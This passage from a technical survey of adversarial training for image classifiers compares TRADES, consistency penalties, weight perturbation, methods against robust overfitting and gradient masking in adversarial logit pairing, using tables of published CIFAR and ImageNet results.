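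They also found that rewarding uncertain predictions helps. If the clean prediction in the example were (0.6, 0.4) instead of (0.8, 0.2), the penalty would fall from 0.33 to 0.08 without changing either predicted class. Jeong and Shin found the opposite for smoothing, where a penalty that rewarded confidence gave larger certified radii. The best level of confidence therefore seems to depend on how the classifier will be used.

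### What the KL divergence does to the clean prediction

Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, examine how the KL penalty changes each of the two predictions. Let p and z be the probabilities and scores for the clean image, and p′ and z′ those for the attacked one. They prove that the KL divergence has the same gradients as

¼ Σⱼ Σₖ pⱼ pₖ [ (zⱼ − zₖ) − (z′ⱼ − z′ₖ) ]² + H(p, p′)

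The first term sends a gradient only to the clean scores z and pulls them towards the attacked scores. The second sends a gradient only to the attacked prediction p′ and pulls it towards the clean prediction.

In the example with (0.8, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.6), the penalty raises the attacked score for "cat" with a gradient of 0.4β, as intended, but it also lowers the clean score for "cat" with a gradient of 0.29β. The label loss raises the clean score with a gradient of only 0.2, so above β = 0.7 the combined gradient makes the correct clean prediction less confident. At β = 6, the downward gradient is more than eight times the upward one. Both predictions come from the same weights, so the actual change also depends on how they interact, but this is one way a large β can reduce clean accuracy.

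Cui and colleagues then alter the first term. The weight pⱼpₖ is 0.25 for a prediction of (0.5, 0.5) but only 0.0099 for (0.99, 0.01), so confident predictions contribute almost nothing to the term. They raise the weight to the power 0.4, which reduces the ratio between these two cases from 25 to about 3.6. They also compute the weights from averages over a class, because a single image's prediction may be wrong. The table gives their results on CIFAR-100 in per cent.

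| Penalty | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 62.87 | 30.29 |
| Decoupled form with the same gradients | 62.54 | 30.20 |
| First term also trains the attacked prediction | 62.69 | 30.42 |
| The same, with flatter weights | 64.15 | 31.70 |
| The same, with flatter weights from class averages | 65.76 | 31.91 |

The first two rows should be identical in theory, so the difference between them roughly shows how much training runs vary. By that standard, the change in the third row has little effect on robustness. Flatter weights clearly help, and class averages mainly improve clean accuracy. Together the changes add 2.9 points of clean accuracy and 1.6 points of robust accuracy. The trade-off that TRADES produces at a given β therefore comes partly from the KL divergence, and a different measure of disagreement can improve both accuracies.

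### Losses with H-consistency bounds

The theory behind TRADES compares a classifier with the best of all possible classifiers, but a given network can represent only some of them. Mao and colleagues use a stricter kind of guarantee, called an H-consistency bound, where H is the set of classifiers that the network can represent. It limits how far a classifier's error lies above the lowest error in H, given how far its surrogate loss lies above the lowest loss in H. For ordinary classification with cross-entropy, in the simplest case,

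excess error ≤ √(2 × excess loss)

An excess loss of 0.02 then allows an excess error of at most 0.2. In general, the bound also contains correction terms for what H cannot represent.

For robustness, Mao and colleagues derive a loss called ADV-COMP-SUM. In its simplest version it is

H(y, F(x)) + ν · max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of ‖Δ(x′) − Δ(x)‖₂

Δ(x) lists the differences between the score of the correct class and the score of every other class, and ν has the same role as β. The objective is again a label loss plus a consistency penalty under attack, but the penalty compares scores instead of probabilities, as in adversarial logit pairing. This matters for confident predictions. If an attack halves a score difference from 10 to 5 in a two-class problem, the probability of the correct class falls only from 0.99995 to 0.993. The KL divergence is then about 0.006, while the penalty on scores is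 5.

*Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (Zhong, 2025) repeats these results and gives a reason not to simply maximise an ordinary loss over perturbations, as standard adversarial training does. The thesis proves that, under mild assumptions, this approach has no useful H-consistency bound in the adversarial setting for convex losses such as the logistic loss. Such training may still work, but a low loss does not guarantee a low robust error.

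The derivation of the guarantee for ADV-COMP-SUM requires ν to be at least √(K − 1)/ρ, where ρ is a scaling factor for the scores. With ρ = 1, ν must be at least 3 for ten classes and about 10 for a hundred. Mao and colleagues set both ρ and ν to 1 in their experiments, so the derivation does not cover the networks they tested. They also use PGD to approximate the true maximum, as TRADES does.

The results below are in per cent. Network names give the number of layers and the width factor. SVHN is a dataset of photographs of house numbers. Both methods used the same networks and training settings.

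| Dataset | Network | Loss | Clean | PGD-40 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 28-10 | TRADES | 84.33 | 55.92 | 55.19 |
| CIFAR-10 | 28-10 | ADV-COMP-SUM | 84.50 | 57.28 | 55.79 |
| CIFAR-10 | 70-16 | TRADES | 85.34 | 57.90 | 57.05 |
| CIFAR-10 | 70-16 | ADV-COMP-SUM | 86.16 | 59.35 | 57.77 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70-16 | TRADES | 60.56 | 31.39 | 29.93 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70-16 | ADV-COMP-SUM | 63.10 | 33.76 | 31.05 |
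| SVHN | 34-20 | TRADES | 93.03 | 61.01 | 57.84 |
| SVHN | 34-20 | ADV-COMP-SUM | 93.98 | 62.97 | 58.13 |

ADV-COMP-SUM has higher clean and robust accuracy than TRADES in every comparison, although its lead in clean accuracy on the smaller CIFAR-10 network is within the variation between runs. Its lead under AutoAttack is at most half its lead under PGD-40. On CIFAR-10, the lead under AutoAttack is 0.6 to 0.7 points, much smaller than the 1.9 points that TRADES gains from moving to the larger network.

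The comparison uses only one TRADES setting per network. A different β would probably not close the gap on both measures, because every increase in robust accuracy in the CIFAR-10 sweep above came with a loss of clean accuracy.

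## Preventing robust overfitting: consistency between attacked augmentations

The robust accuracy of an adversarially trained network usually peaks partway through training and then falls, even though the network keeps improving on the attacked training images. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) named this decline robust overfitting in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. It affects TRADES as well as ordinary adversarial training, and Tack and colleagues designed their consistency penalty to prevent it.

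### How it appears in the training curves

A network trained on clean images can usually fit its training set almost perfectly without losing test accuracy, so it is common to train for as long as possible. Rice and colleagues found that this practice fails when networks are trained on attacked images. They repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment and cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, after 100 and 150 passes through the data. Robust accuracy on test images jumped to 56.8% shortly after the first cut, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training.

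Accuracy on attacked training images rises while accuracy on attacked test images falls. In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, Wu, Xia and Wang (2020) trained an 18-layer residual network for 200 epochs. Its accuracy on attacked test images peaked at epoch 103. By the end, the network correctly classified 84% of attacked training images but only 43% of attacked test images. In ordinary training, the gap between training and test accuracy on clean images stays below 10 percentage points.

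Rice and colleagues found the same decline on four datasets and in two norms. The table shows their error rates converted to robust accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Norm and budget | Best during training | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 61.0 | 54.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 56.8 | 48.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 71.6 | 68.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 28.1 | 21.4 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 37.3 | 14.5 |
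| ImageNet | ℓ2, 76/255 | 37.0 | 5.2 |

Gradually lowering the learning rate made the curves smoother but did not stop the decline, and the best robust accuracy was lower. Wider networks reached a higher peak robust accuracy but also lost much of it afterwards.

There is no agreed explanation for robust overfitting. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) lists two suspected causes: memorisation of training images that the network cannot classify robustly, and a loss that rises sharply when the weights change slightly. *Does Order Matter* (2026) cites further explanations based on the stability and dynamics of training.

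### Early stopping

The simplest remedy is to save the network after every pass and keep the version with the highest robust accuracy. Choosing that version on the test set would bias the result, so Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images and used those to choose it. The chosen version had 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, compared with 53.3% for the best version at any point in training.

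Much of the apparent advantage of TRADES over Mądry and colleagues' ordinary adversarial training came from comparing an early-stopped network with an overfitted one. The published TRADES robust accuracy of 56.6% under PGD-20 came from a network saved soon after the first cut in the learning rate. When Rice and colleagues ran the TRADES code to the end, robust accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4%. Ordinary adversarial training with early stopping reached 57.7% under the same attack.

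Neither penalties on large weights nor two forms of data augmentation (training on randomly altered images) matched early stopping. Adding unlabelled photographs, with labels supplied by another classifier, did help, and combining this with early stopping raised robust accuracy to 59.8%.

Early stopping prevents the loss of robust accuracy but also forgoes any improvement from the remaining training passes. In the experiment by Wu, Xia and Wang, the early-stopped network classified only about 60% of attacked training images correctly. A method that prevented overfitting could use the remaining passes, so it should achieve higher robust accuracy than the early-stopped network as well as the overfitted final one.

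### Perturbing the weights

Wu, Xia and Wang looked at how much the loss changes when the weights move a little. The change stayed small until robust accuracy peaked, then grew steadily as the gap between training and test robustness widened. Their method, adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), trains the network to have a low loss even when its weights change.

1. Attack the batch of images with PGD as usual.
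2. Move the weights in the direction that most increases the loss on the attacked batch. In the main experiments, the change in each layer is at most 0.5% of the norm of that layer's weights.
3. Compute the gradient at these altered weights.
4. Return to the original weights and apply the update there.

This adds about 8% to training time. On CIFAR-100, AWP raised robust accuracy under PGD-20 from 20.8% to 30.3% at the end of training, and from 27.2% to 30.7% at the best checkpoint. The gain is larger at the end because the baseline has overfitted by then. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) also attributes AWP's benefit mainly to suppressing robust overfitting, and reports that large weight perturbations lower even the best robust accuracy.

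AWP also beats early stopping under AutoAttack. It raised the best robust accuracy of a 34-layer wide residual network on CIFAR-10 from 52.6% to 54.0% for ordinary adversarial training and from 53.1% to 56.2% for TRADES.

### Two augmented copies, each attacked

Tack and colleagues began by varying the data augmentation. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 normally uses random crops and horizontal flips. When they removed both, test robust accuracy rose only during the first 5% of training and then fell. The decline was much smaller when they added AutoAugment, a varied set of image transformations developed for ordinary training, and Cutout, which blanks out a square of the image.

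Their penalty makes further use of the augmented copies. Let x₁ and x₂ be two random augmentations of an image x with label y, and let δ₁ and δ₂ be the perturbations that an attack finds for each. The loss is

½ [ H(y, F(x₁ + δ₁)) + H(y, F(x₂ + δ₂)) ] + β · JS( F̂(x₁ + δ₁), F̂(x₂ + δ₂) )

The first part is the ordinary adversarial training loss, averaged over the two copies. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and F̂ is a sharpened version of the prediction, computed by dividing the class scores by a temperature of 0.5 before applying the softmax. This is the same as squaring each probability and rescaling the results to sum to one, so a prediction of (0.6, 0.4) becomes about (0.69, 0.31). Tack and colleagues sharpen the predictions because adversarially trained networks are less confident than ordinary ones.

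Suppose the network returns (0.6, 0.4) for cat and dog on one attacked copy of a cat and (0.3, 0.7) on the other.

- label loss: ½ (−ln 0.6 − ln 0.3) ≈ 0.86
- Jensen–Shannon divergence without sharpening: 0.05
- Jensen–Shannon divergence after sharpening to (0.69, 0.31) and (0.16, 0.84): 0.16
- total at β = 1: 1.01

The consistency term usually has weight β = 1. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is at most ln 2 ≈ 0.69, which discourages the network from collapsing to a constant prediction. On a balanced set of ten classes, a constant prediction has an average label loss of at least ln 10 ≈ 2.30, so any network with a label loss below 1.61 has a lower total loss, however much its predictions disagree.

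One training step on CIFAR-10 runs as follows.

1. Augment each image twice, independently.
2. Attack each copy with ten PGD steps of 2/255, within a budget of 8/255. With ordinary adversarial training, the attack raises the label loss and ignores the disagreement between copies.
3. Run the network on both attacked copies and compute the average label loss.
4. Sharpen both predictions, compute their divergence and add it to the loss.
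5. Update the weights once.

Each step takes about twice as much computation as in ordinary adversarial training because it runs two attacks. Halving the number of passes from 200 to 100 removes the extra computation and lowers robust accuracy under AutoAttack only from 48.57% to 48.50%.

For TRADES, the same penalty is added to the existing one between clean and attacked predictions. The choice of divergence matters more here than the temperature, which changed robust accuracy by less than a percentage point when varied between 0.5 and 5. With the Jensen–Shannon divergence, TRADES reached 47.7% under AutoAttack at the end of training. With a KL divergence it reached 43.3%, below the 46.3% of TRADES alone, although it scored well under PGD. The KL penalty reduced the network's average confidence on clean images to 0.37, and Tack and colleagues suspect that this made the network vulnerable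 to AutoAttack.

### Why attacked predictions might be worth matching

Tack and colleagues argue that attacks on two augmented copies of an image should have the same effect, because an attack shows which class the network treats as most similar to the correct one. They found that when the network misclassified an attacked image, 77.45% of the time it predicted the wrong class it had rated most probable on the clean image. With nine wrong classes, chance would give about 11%.

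That figure probably overstates how often an attack changes a correct answer to the runner-up. If the network already misclassifies the clean image, its prediction is already the most probable wrong class, and the attack doesn't have to change it. The network had 86.5% clean accuracy and 56.4% robust accuracy, so almost a third of the misclassified attacked images were probably misclassified before the attack. If all of those count as matches, the share is about 67% among images whose correct answer the attack changed. This is still far above chance and shows that attacks follow a pattern, but it doesn't show that enforcing the pattern improves robustness.

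A comparison of penalties tests the second point more directly. All three networks below used AutoAugment, and the figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Penalty | Clean | PGD with 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.41 | 55.18 |
| Between clean copies | 88.01 | 53.11 |
| Between attacked copies | 86.45 | 56.38 |

Enforcing agreement between clean copies improves clean accuracy but reduces robustness. Attacking only one of the two copies also reduced robustness, to 53.20%. The penalty therefore has to compare two attacked copies to make the network more robust.

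### Final and best checkpoints

The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack in per cent. "Final" is the network at the end of training, and "best" is the saved version with the highest robust accuracy under PGD. The small network has 18 layers and the wide one has 34.

| Dataset and network | Training | Final | Final with penalty | Best | Best with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small | Adversarial training | 40.43 | 48.57 | 47.63 | 49.05 |
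| CIFAR-10, small | TRADES | 46.32 | 47.68 | 49.32 | 49.01 |
| CIFAR-10, small | MART | 43.46 | 48.91 | 46.74 | 48.95 |
| CIFAR-10, wide | Adversarial training | 45.62 | 52.36 | 51.24 | 54.08 |
| CIFAR-10, wide | TRADES | 46.17 | 51.94 | 53.02 | 53.11 |
| CIFAR-10, wide | MART | 44.96 | 52.41 | 50.62 | 53.33 |
| CIFAR-100, small | Adversarial training | 19.85 | 24.55 | 25.38 | 25.52 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, small | Adversarial training | 9.63 | 15.69 | 16.03 | 16.90 |

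The method reduces robust overfitting. For adversarial training on the wide network, the drop in robust accuracy from the best checkpoint to the final one shrinks from 5.6 points to 1.7. Final robust accuracy rises in every row, by 1.4 to 8.1 points. Clean accuracy also rises, from 86.4% to 89.8% on the wide network and from 57.1% to 62.7% on CIFAR-100.

The gains over early stopping are much smaller. They range from 1.4 to 2.8 points for adversarial training and MART on CIFAR-10. TRADES gains nothing on the small network and almost nothing on the wide one, and the gain on CIFAR-100 is 0.1 points. Tack and colleagues write that their method improves both the best and the final accuracy throughout, but their AutoAttack result for TRADES on the small network contradicts this.

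Variation between runs is too small to explain the larger differences. Over five runs of adversarial training on the small network, final accuracy under AutoAttack had a standard deviation of 0.3 points without the penalty and 0.1 with it.

### Other attacks, corrupted images and small training sets

Tack and colleagues also compared their method with AWP, which is a fairer test than comparing it with an overfitted network. The table gives results for the small network at the end of training on CIFAR-10. All three versions were trained only on ℓ∞ attacks. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values. Except for the AutoAttack figure, all robust accuracies are for PGD with 100 steps.

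| Test | Adversarial training | With AWP | With augmentation and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 84.57 | 80.34 | 86.45 |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 44.86 | 55.39 | 56.38 |
| ℓ∞, 8/255, AutoAttack | 40.43 | 49.60 | 48.57 |
| ℓ2, 150/255 | 52.56 | 61.39 | 65.81 |
| ℓ2, 300/255 | 25.68 | 36.05 | 36.87 |
| ℓ1, 2000/255 | 45.96 | 56.30 | 58.66 |
| ℓ1, 4000/255 | 36.85 | 48.37 | 50.79 |

AWP is one point ahead of the consistency method under AutoAttack, the strongest test in the table, but its clean accuracy is six points lower. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, the consistency method leads AWP by 0.2 and 0.4 points under AutoAttack and by about ten points on clean images. Most users would value the higher clean accuracy more than one point of robustness.

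Clean accuracy also seems to explain part of the consistency method's advantage on unfamiliar attacks. In the two ℓ2 rows, the method's lead over AWP falls from 4.4 points at the smaller budget to 0.8 at the larger one, where clean accuracy matters less.

The method also reduces errors on images with ordinary damage. Tack and colleagues tested it on a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with 19 types of corruption, such as snow and blur. It lowered the average error from 24.0% to 21.8% for adversarial training and from 25.5% to 24.0% for TRADES. Training on clean images alone gave an average error of 27.0%.

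With only 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images, the consistency method reached 41.2% robust accuracy, compared with 34.7% for AWP. A substitute for early stopping would be most useful on small datasets, because holding out images to choose a checkpoint leaves even fewer for training. But the consistency method also used richer augmentation, which is especially valuable when images are scarce, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty.

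### How much the penalty adds to augmentation

The main results have the same problem because the baselines used only crops and flips. An experiment on the small network adds the components one at a time, which separates their effects.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | PGD with 100 steps (%) | Average corruption error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Crops and flips | 44.86 | 24.03 |
| + Cutout | 49.95 | 24.05 |
| + AutoAugment | 55.18 | 23.38 |
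| + consistency penalty | 56.38 | 22.06 |

Richer augmentation accounts for 10.3 of the 11.5 points of robust accuracy gained, and the consistency penalty adds the other 1.2. Some of that 1.2 could come from training on two copies per step, but the version with half as many passes still scored 56.10%, so the penalty adds about 0.9 points with equal compute. On corrupted images, the penalty contributes twice as much as augmentation.

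Later reruns tested the penalty with only crops and flips. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) compared early-stopped networks on CIFAR-10 over three runs. The penalty raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.7% to 47.7% on an 18-layer network but made no measurable difference on a wide 28-layer network (51.0% without it, 50.8% with it).

Adding the penalty to ordinary adversarial training that already uses AutoAugment or a similar augmentation scheme should therefore raise robust and clean accuracy by only about one percentage point each.

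### The disagreement over augmentation

Rice and colleagues tested Cutout and MixUp, which blends pairs of images, and concluded that richer augmentation does not help adversarial training. With Cutout, final robust accuracy was 51.2%, well above the overfitted baseline but below the 53.1% from early stopping. The best accuracy during training was 53.3% with or without Cutout. Gowal and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2020.

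Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. Augmentation looks very effective when compared with the final network, but nearly useless when compared with the best checkpoint from training. Tack and colleagues mainly report final networks, while the earlier work compared augmentation with early stopping.

Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, found that augmentation also improves the best result if training averages the weights. Weight averaging keeps a second set of weights θ′ and updates it after every step:

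θ′ ← 0.999 · θ′ + 0.001 · θ

Testing uses the averaged weights, while training continues on θ. Rebuffi and colleagues trained a wide 28-layer network on CIFAR-10 with TRADES and compared crops with CutMix, which replaces a patch of one image with a patch from another. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent under a combination of attacks similar to AutoAttack.

| Augmentation | Without averaging | With averaging |
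|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3 | 49.7 |
| Crops | 53.7 | 54.4 |
| CutMix | 52.5 | 57.5 |

CutMix alone is slightly worse than crops, as in the earlier findings, but with weight averaging it is three points better. Rebuffi and colleagues explain this by comparing networks saved at different times in the same run. With CutMix, robust accuracy stays level late in training, but the mistakes change. On the 10,000 test images, each of three saved versions made about 888 errors that neither of the others made. Averaging the weights works like a vote among such versions. With crops alone, the later versions have overfitted, so including too many of them in the average lowers robust accuracy.

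The benefit depends on the network and the augmentation. On an 18-layer network, CutMix raised robust accuracy by 1.8 points but lowered clean accuracy by 2.6. MixUp helped much less than CutMix, and some colour changes, such as inverting the image, were harmful. Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that useful augmentations must preserve fine local detail, which CutMix leaves intact within each patch.

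Whether AutoAugment helps remains disputed. Tack and colleagues attribute the conflicting results to the base method, since the work that found no benefit used TRADES. In their own test with TRADES, AutoAugment also didn't help, reaching 46.0% accuracy under AutoAttack compared with 46.3% for crops and flips. They suspect that heavily altered images make TRADES networks too uncertain. Using crops and flips for the first 100 passes and AutoAugment for the rest gave 48.5%.

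That last figure is higher than the 47.7% that TRADES reached with the consistency penalty at the end of training. A better augmentation schedule helped TRADES more than the penalty did, although early stopping without either did better still, at 49.3%. Tack and colleagues did not test their penalty with weight averaging, so their results do not show whether the penalty would improve the combination that Rebuffi and colleagues recommend.

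### Agreement with an averaged teacher

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Alleviating Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training With Consistency Regularization*, combined weight averaging with a consistency penalty. They adapted a semi-supervised method called Mean Teacher, in which the network in training is the student and the running average of its weights is the teacher. The loss is

H(y, F_student(x′)) + β · ‖F_student(x′) − F_teacher(x)‖²

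where x′ is the attacked image. The student has to give the attacked image the same prediction that the teacher gives the clean one. Only the student learns from the gradient, so the penalty does not pull the clean prediction towards the attacked one, as the KL penalty in TRADES does.

The penalty starts after the first cut in the learning rate, when robust overfitting normally begins, and its weight rises gradually to β = 30. Applying it from the start of training lowered clean accuracy from 83.6% to 79.5%, because the teacher's early predictions are poor targets.

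Zhang, Gao and colleagues also reran Tack and colleagues' method. The table gives the clean and AutoAttack accuracy of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, in per cent, with the AutoAttack figures taken from the best checkpoint. The gap is the difference between robust accuracy on training and test images at the end of training, in percentage points.

| Training | Clean | AutoAttack | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
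| Adversarial training | 83.62 | 46.96 | 42.05 |
| + agreement between attacked copies | 84.73 | 49.16 | 17.64 |
| + agreement with teacher | 83.56 | 50.75 | 17.41 |
| TRADES | 82.69 | 49.57 | 26.17 |
| + agreement between attacked copies | 82.94 | 49.34 | 12.25 |
| + agreement with teacher | 82.36 | 51.16 | 15.50 |

The rerun confirms that penalising disagreement between attacked copies does not improve early-stopped TRADES. TRADES with this penalty has the smallest gap in the table but is slightly less robust than TRADES alone. A small gap is a poor measure of success because the gap can shrink when the network does worse on the training images.

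Agreement with the teacher raised the accuracy of both base methods under AutoAttack by 3.8 and 1.6 points. On a wide 28-layer network, the gains were 1.9 and 2.9 points, but clean accuracy fell by 2.3 points with adversarial training.

To find out which component matters, Zhang, Gao and colleagues tested the method without averaging. The gap stayed almost as small, and robust accuracy eventually came close to the teacher's. They conclude that the penalty reduces overfitting, while averaging adds a little robustness.

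They go further and call consistency a fundamental mechanism behind most remedies for robust overfitting, which is too broad a claim. TRADES has a consistency penalty in its loss, yet it still lost almost seven points between its best and final checkpoints on the wide network of Tack and colleagues. The details of the penalty, including which predictions it compares and which of them it can change, evidently matter more than its presence.

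### Robust Alignment

Wang and colleagues question whether predictions should stay the same under attack. They argue that a network's internal response should change in proportion to the perturbation, as long as the final answer remains correct. In their ideal, Robust Alignment, moving a fraction μ of the way from an image x to its attacked version x′ should change every layer's output by μ times its total change between x and x′.

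The idea grew out of an experiment on images near the decision boundary. Wang and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 and defined a boundary image as one that the network classifies correctly but that an attack within 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual budget, can make it misclassify. They attacked these images either within the smaller budget or not at all. Robust accuracy hardly changed, and the smaller budget improved clean accuracy. Weakening the attack on all the other images instead greatly reduced robustness.

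They infer that full attacks on boundary images complicate the decision boundary without making the network more robust. A simpler explanation is that there are few such images. The accuracy of Tack and colleagues' adversarially trained network falls from 84.6% on clean images to 65.9% at a budget of 4/255. If the decline is roughly even, attacks within 0.8/255 change the network's answer on only about 4% of test images. The share among training images may differ, but so small a group could not affect overall robustness much, however it was treated in training.

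The resulting method, RAAT, uses the smaller budget for boundary images and adds a new consistency penalty. It makes two augmented copies x₁ and x₂ of an image, attacks both to get x₁′ and x₂′, and draws a random mixing weight λ between 0 and 1. The penalty is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between

F(λx₁′ + (1 − λ)x₂′) and λF(x₁) + (1 − λ)F(x₂)

If the clean predictions are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.3) and λ is 0.5, the network should return (0.8, 0.2) on an equal blend of the two attacked copies. Tack and colleagues compare only the two attacked copies, whereas this penalty also covers the points between them. The penalty applies only to images that the network classifies correctly, so it does not stabilise wrong answers.

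Wang and colleagues support the method with two theorems. The first concerns two classes drawn from Gaussian distributions in d dimensions. Earlier work had proved that a single labelled example can be enough to train an accurate classifier here, while a robust one needs a number of examples that grows at least as fast as √d/log d. Adding about √d unlabelled examples to the labelled one can be enough for robustness. The proof requires these examples to be new and independent, but RAAT uses altered copies of existing images. The theorem is also misstated, because it describes a gap between two error rates that grows without limit as d increases, which is impossible when error rates cannot exceed 1.

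In the second theorem, the penalty is a squared difference and the perturbation budget shrinks towards zero. The penalty then equals the square of a sum over the network's derivatives, in which the derivative of order k has the coefficient

((1 − λ) − (1 − λ)ᵏ) / k!

For λ = 0.5, the coefficients are 0.125 for the second derivative and 0.0625 for the third. The coefficient for the first derivative is always zero, so the penalty discourages curvature but not steepness. This limits what the theorem can explain, because Goodfellow and colleagues used a steep linear function to show how small perturbations cause large changes. The theorem also assumes a budget close to zero and leaves out the attack, so only experiments can show a benefit at 8/255.

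The table gives their CIFAR-10 results in per cent, for the best checkpoint and averaged over three runs. All methods used only crops and flips. RAAT++ is a variant that adds elements of MART.

| Training | Clean, 18 layers | AutoAttack, 18 layers | Clean, wide 28 layers | AutoAttack, wide 28 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 82.92 | 46.74 | 87.49 | 50.96 |
| TRADES | 79.67 | 47.62 | 85.35 | 51.88 |
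| Agreement between attacked copies | 83.42 | 47.72 | 86.90 | 50.83 |
| RAAT | 83.69 | 47.94 | 87.54 | 51.76 |
| RAAT++ | 79.70 | 47.50 | 82.80 | 52.10 |

RAAT improves on adversarial training by about a point under AutoAttack without losing clean accuracy. Its lead over enforcing agreement between attacked copies is no larger than the variation between runs on the smaller network, but is 0.9 points on the wide network. RAAT++ is more robust than RAAT on the wide network but loses almost five points of clean accuracy.

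Wang and colleagues also added their method to ReBAT, an existing method that includes weight averaging. On another 18-layer network, this raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 50.7% to 51.7% and clean accuracy from 82.1% to 82.8%. Adversarial training with weight averaging alone reached 49.9% robust accuracy and 83.5% clean accuracy.

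## Testing whether empirical robustness is real

The robust accuracies in the last two sections depend on attacks finding the adversarial perturbations that exist. Under gradient masking, the classifier's gradients do not help an attack find these perturbations, so the attack fails even though the classifier is not robust.

Consistency training can make a network appear robust only because PGD fails to find its adversarial examples. The penalty between an image x and its attacked copy x′ is small if predictions are stable throughout the perturbation budget, but it is also small if PGD stops at a harmless point. Gradient descent on the weights lowers the loss in whichever of these ways is easier.

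### Flat and rough losses

PGD stalls when the computed gradient of the loss is zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy is a weighted sum of the gradients of the class scores, where each wrong class k has weight pₖ, its predicted probability, and the correct class y has weight p_y − 1. When the network is almost certain of the correct class, all these weights are close to zero. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so it can normally still move when the gradient is tiny. But once the correct class's score leads the others by more than about 100, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the weights to exactly zero and PGD does not move. Multiplying every score by the same positive constant can create such a lead without changing any predicted class, so the decision boundary stays the same.

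A rough loss has a similar effect. Suppose the score for "cat" leads by 2 on the original photograph and trails by 1 at the edge of the budget. If the lead shrinks steadily in between, PGD follows the slope to the edge. If the same decline has small ripples, the gradient changes sign every few brightness levels, and PGD can get stuck at the first ripple, where "cat" still leads by almost 2 and the computed penalty is close to zero.

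Ordinary adversarial training also relies on PGD and can also produce models that seem more robust than they are, as the collapse of one-step training shows. But the clearest failures come from methods that match one prediction to another.

### Adversarial logit pairing

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, wanted to make adversarial training work on ImageNet. Adversarial training teaches a network that x and x′ have the same label, but not that x′ resembles x more than it resembles other images in the class. Adversarial logit pairing (ALP) adds that information by penalising differences between the class scores, or logits, z(x) and z(x′):

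H(y, F(x)) + H(y, F(x′)) + β · ‖z(x) − z(x′)‖²

Kannan and colleagues also tried two penalties that take less compute because they need no attack. Clean logit pairing penalises differences between the scores of two randomly chosen clean images, usually from different classes, and logit squeezing penalises large scores. To their surprise, clean logit pairing gave high robust accuracy on MNIST and SVHN. In hindsight this was a warning, because that penalty never compares an image with a perturbed copy of itself.

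"Adversarial Logit Pairing" reported that ALP raised robust accuracy on ImageNet from 3.9% to 27.9% with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. The attacks were targeted at one particular wrong class and took at most ten steps of at most 2/255. Ten such steps can move a pixel value by 20/255, but a random starting point can be up to 32/255 from the opposite edge of the budget, so the attack had limited ability to correct a bad start.

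In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) attacked the ImageNet model released with the ALP code. Raising the number of PGD steps from the default of 20 to 100 lowered its accuracy significantly. With up to 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the attack produced the chosen wrong class for 98.6% of images. An untargeted attack, which accepts any wrong class, lowered accuracy to 0.1%. Plots showed that the loss around test images was bumpier than for an ordinary network, and PGD needed more steps to succeed.

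Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but told Engstrom and colleagues that the published figures came from other, unreleased models. The 27.9% figure therefore remains untested. The released model had also learned its labels from clean images only, whereas Kannan and colleagues mainly recommended combining ALP with adversarial training.

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested that combination and the two penalties that need less computation. They tuned PGD's step size and number of steps, then restarted it from 10,000 random points on MNIST and 100 on the other datasets. The table gives accuracy in per cent on 1,000 test images. The budget was 0.3 on MNIST and 16/255 elsewhere. "Half" means that half of each training batch consisted of attacked images.

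| Dataset | Training | Default PGD | More and larger steps | With restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Logit squeezing | 70.6 | 39.0 | 5.0 |
| MNIST | Clean logit pairing | 62.4 | 29.1 | 4.1 |
| MNIST | Adversarial training (half) | 95.6 | 93.1 | 88.2 |
| MNIST | Adversarial training (half) + ALP | 97.2 | 95.3 | 89.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Logit squeezing | 27.0 | 7.0 | 1.7 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ALP, released model | 31.8 | 10.0 | 3.6 |
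| Tiny-ImageNet | Adversarial training (all) | 25.5 | 19.5 | 16.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Adversarial training (all) + ALP | 25.4 | 19.6 | 16.5 |

On Tiny-ImageNet, the released ALP model ranks first under the default attack but last under the strongest one. The penalties that take less compute provide almost no robustness. Adding ALP to adversarial training has a small, mixed effect. It raises accuracy by 1.7 points in the MNIST rows above, but lowers it from 88.0% to 85.7% when every MNIST training image is attacked. Mosbach and colleagues were unsure whether even the gains were real, since ALP also distorts the loss surface.

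### The four parts of AutoAttack

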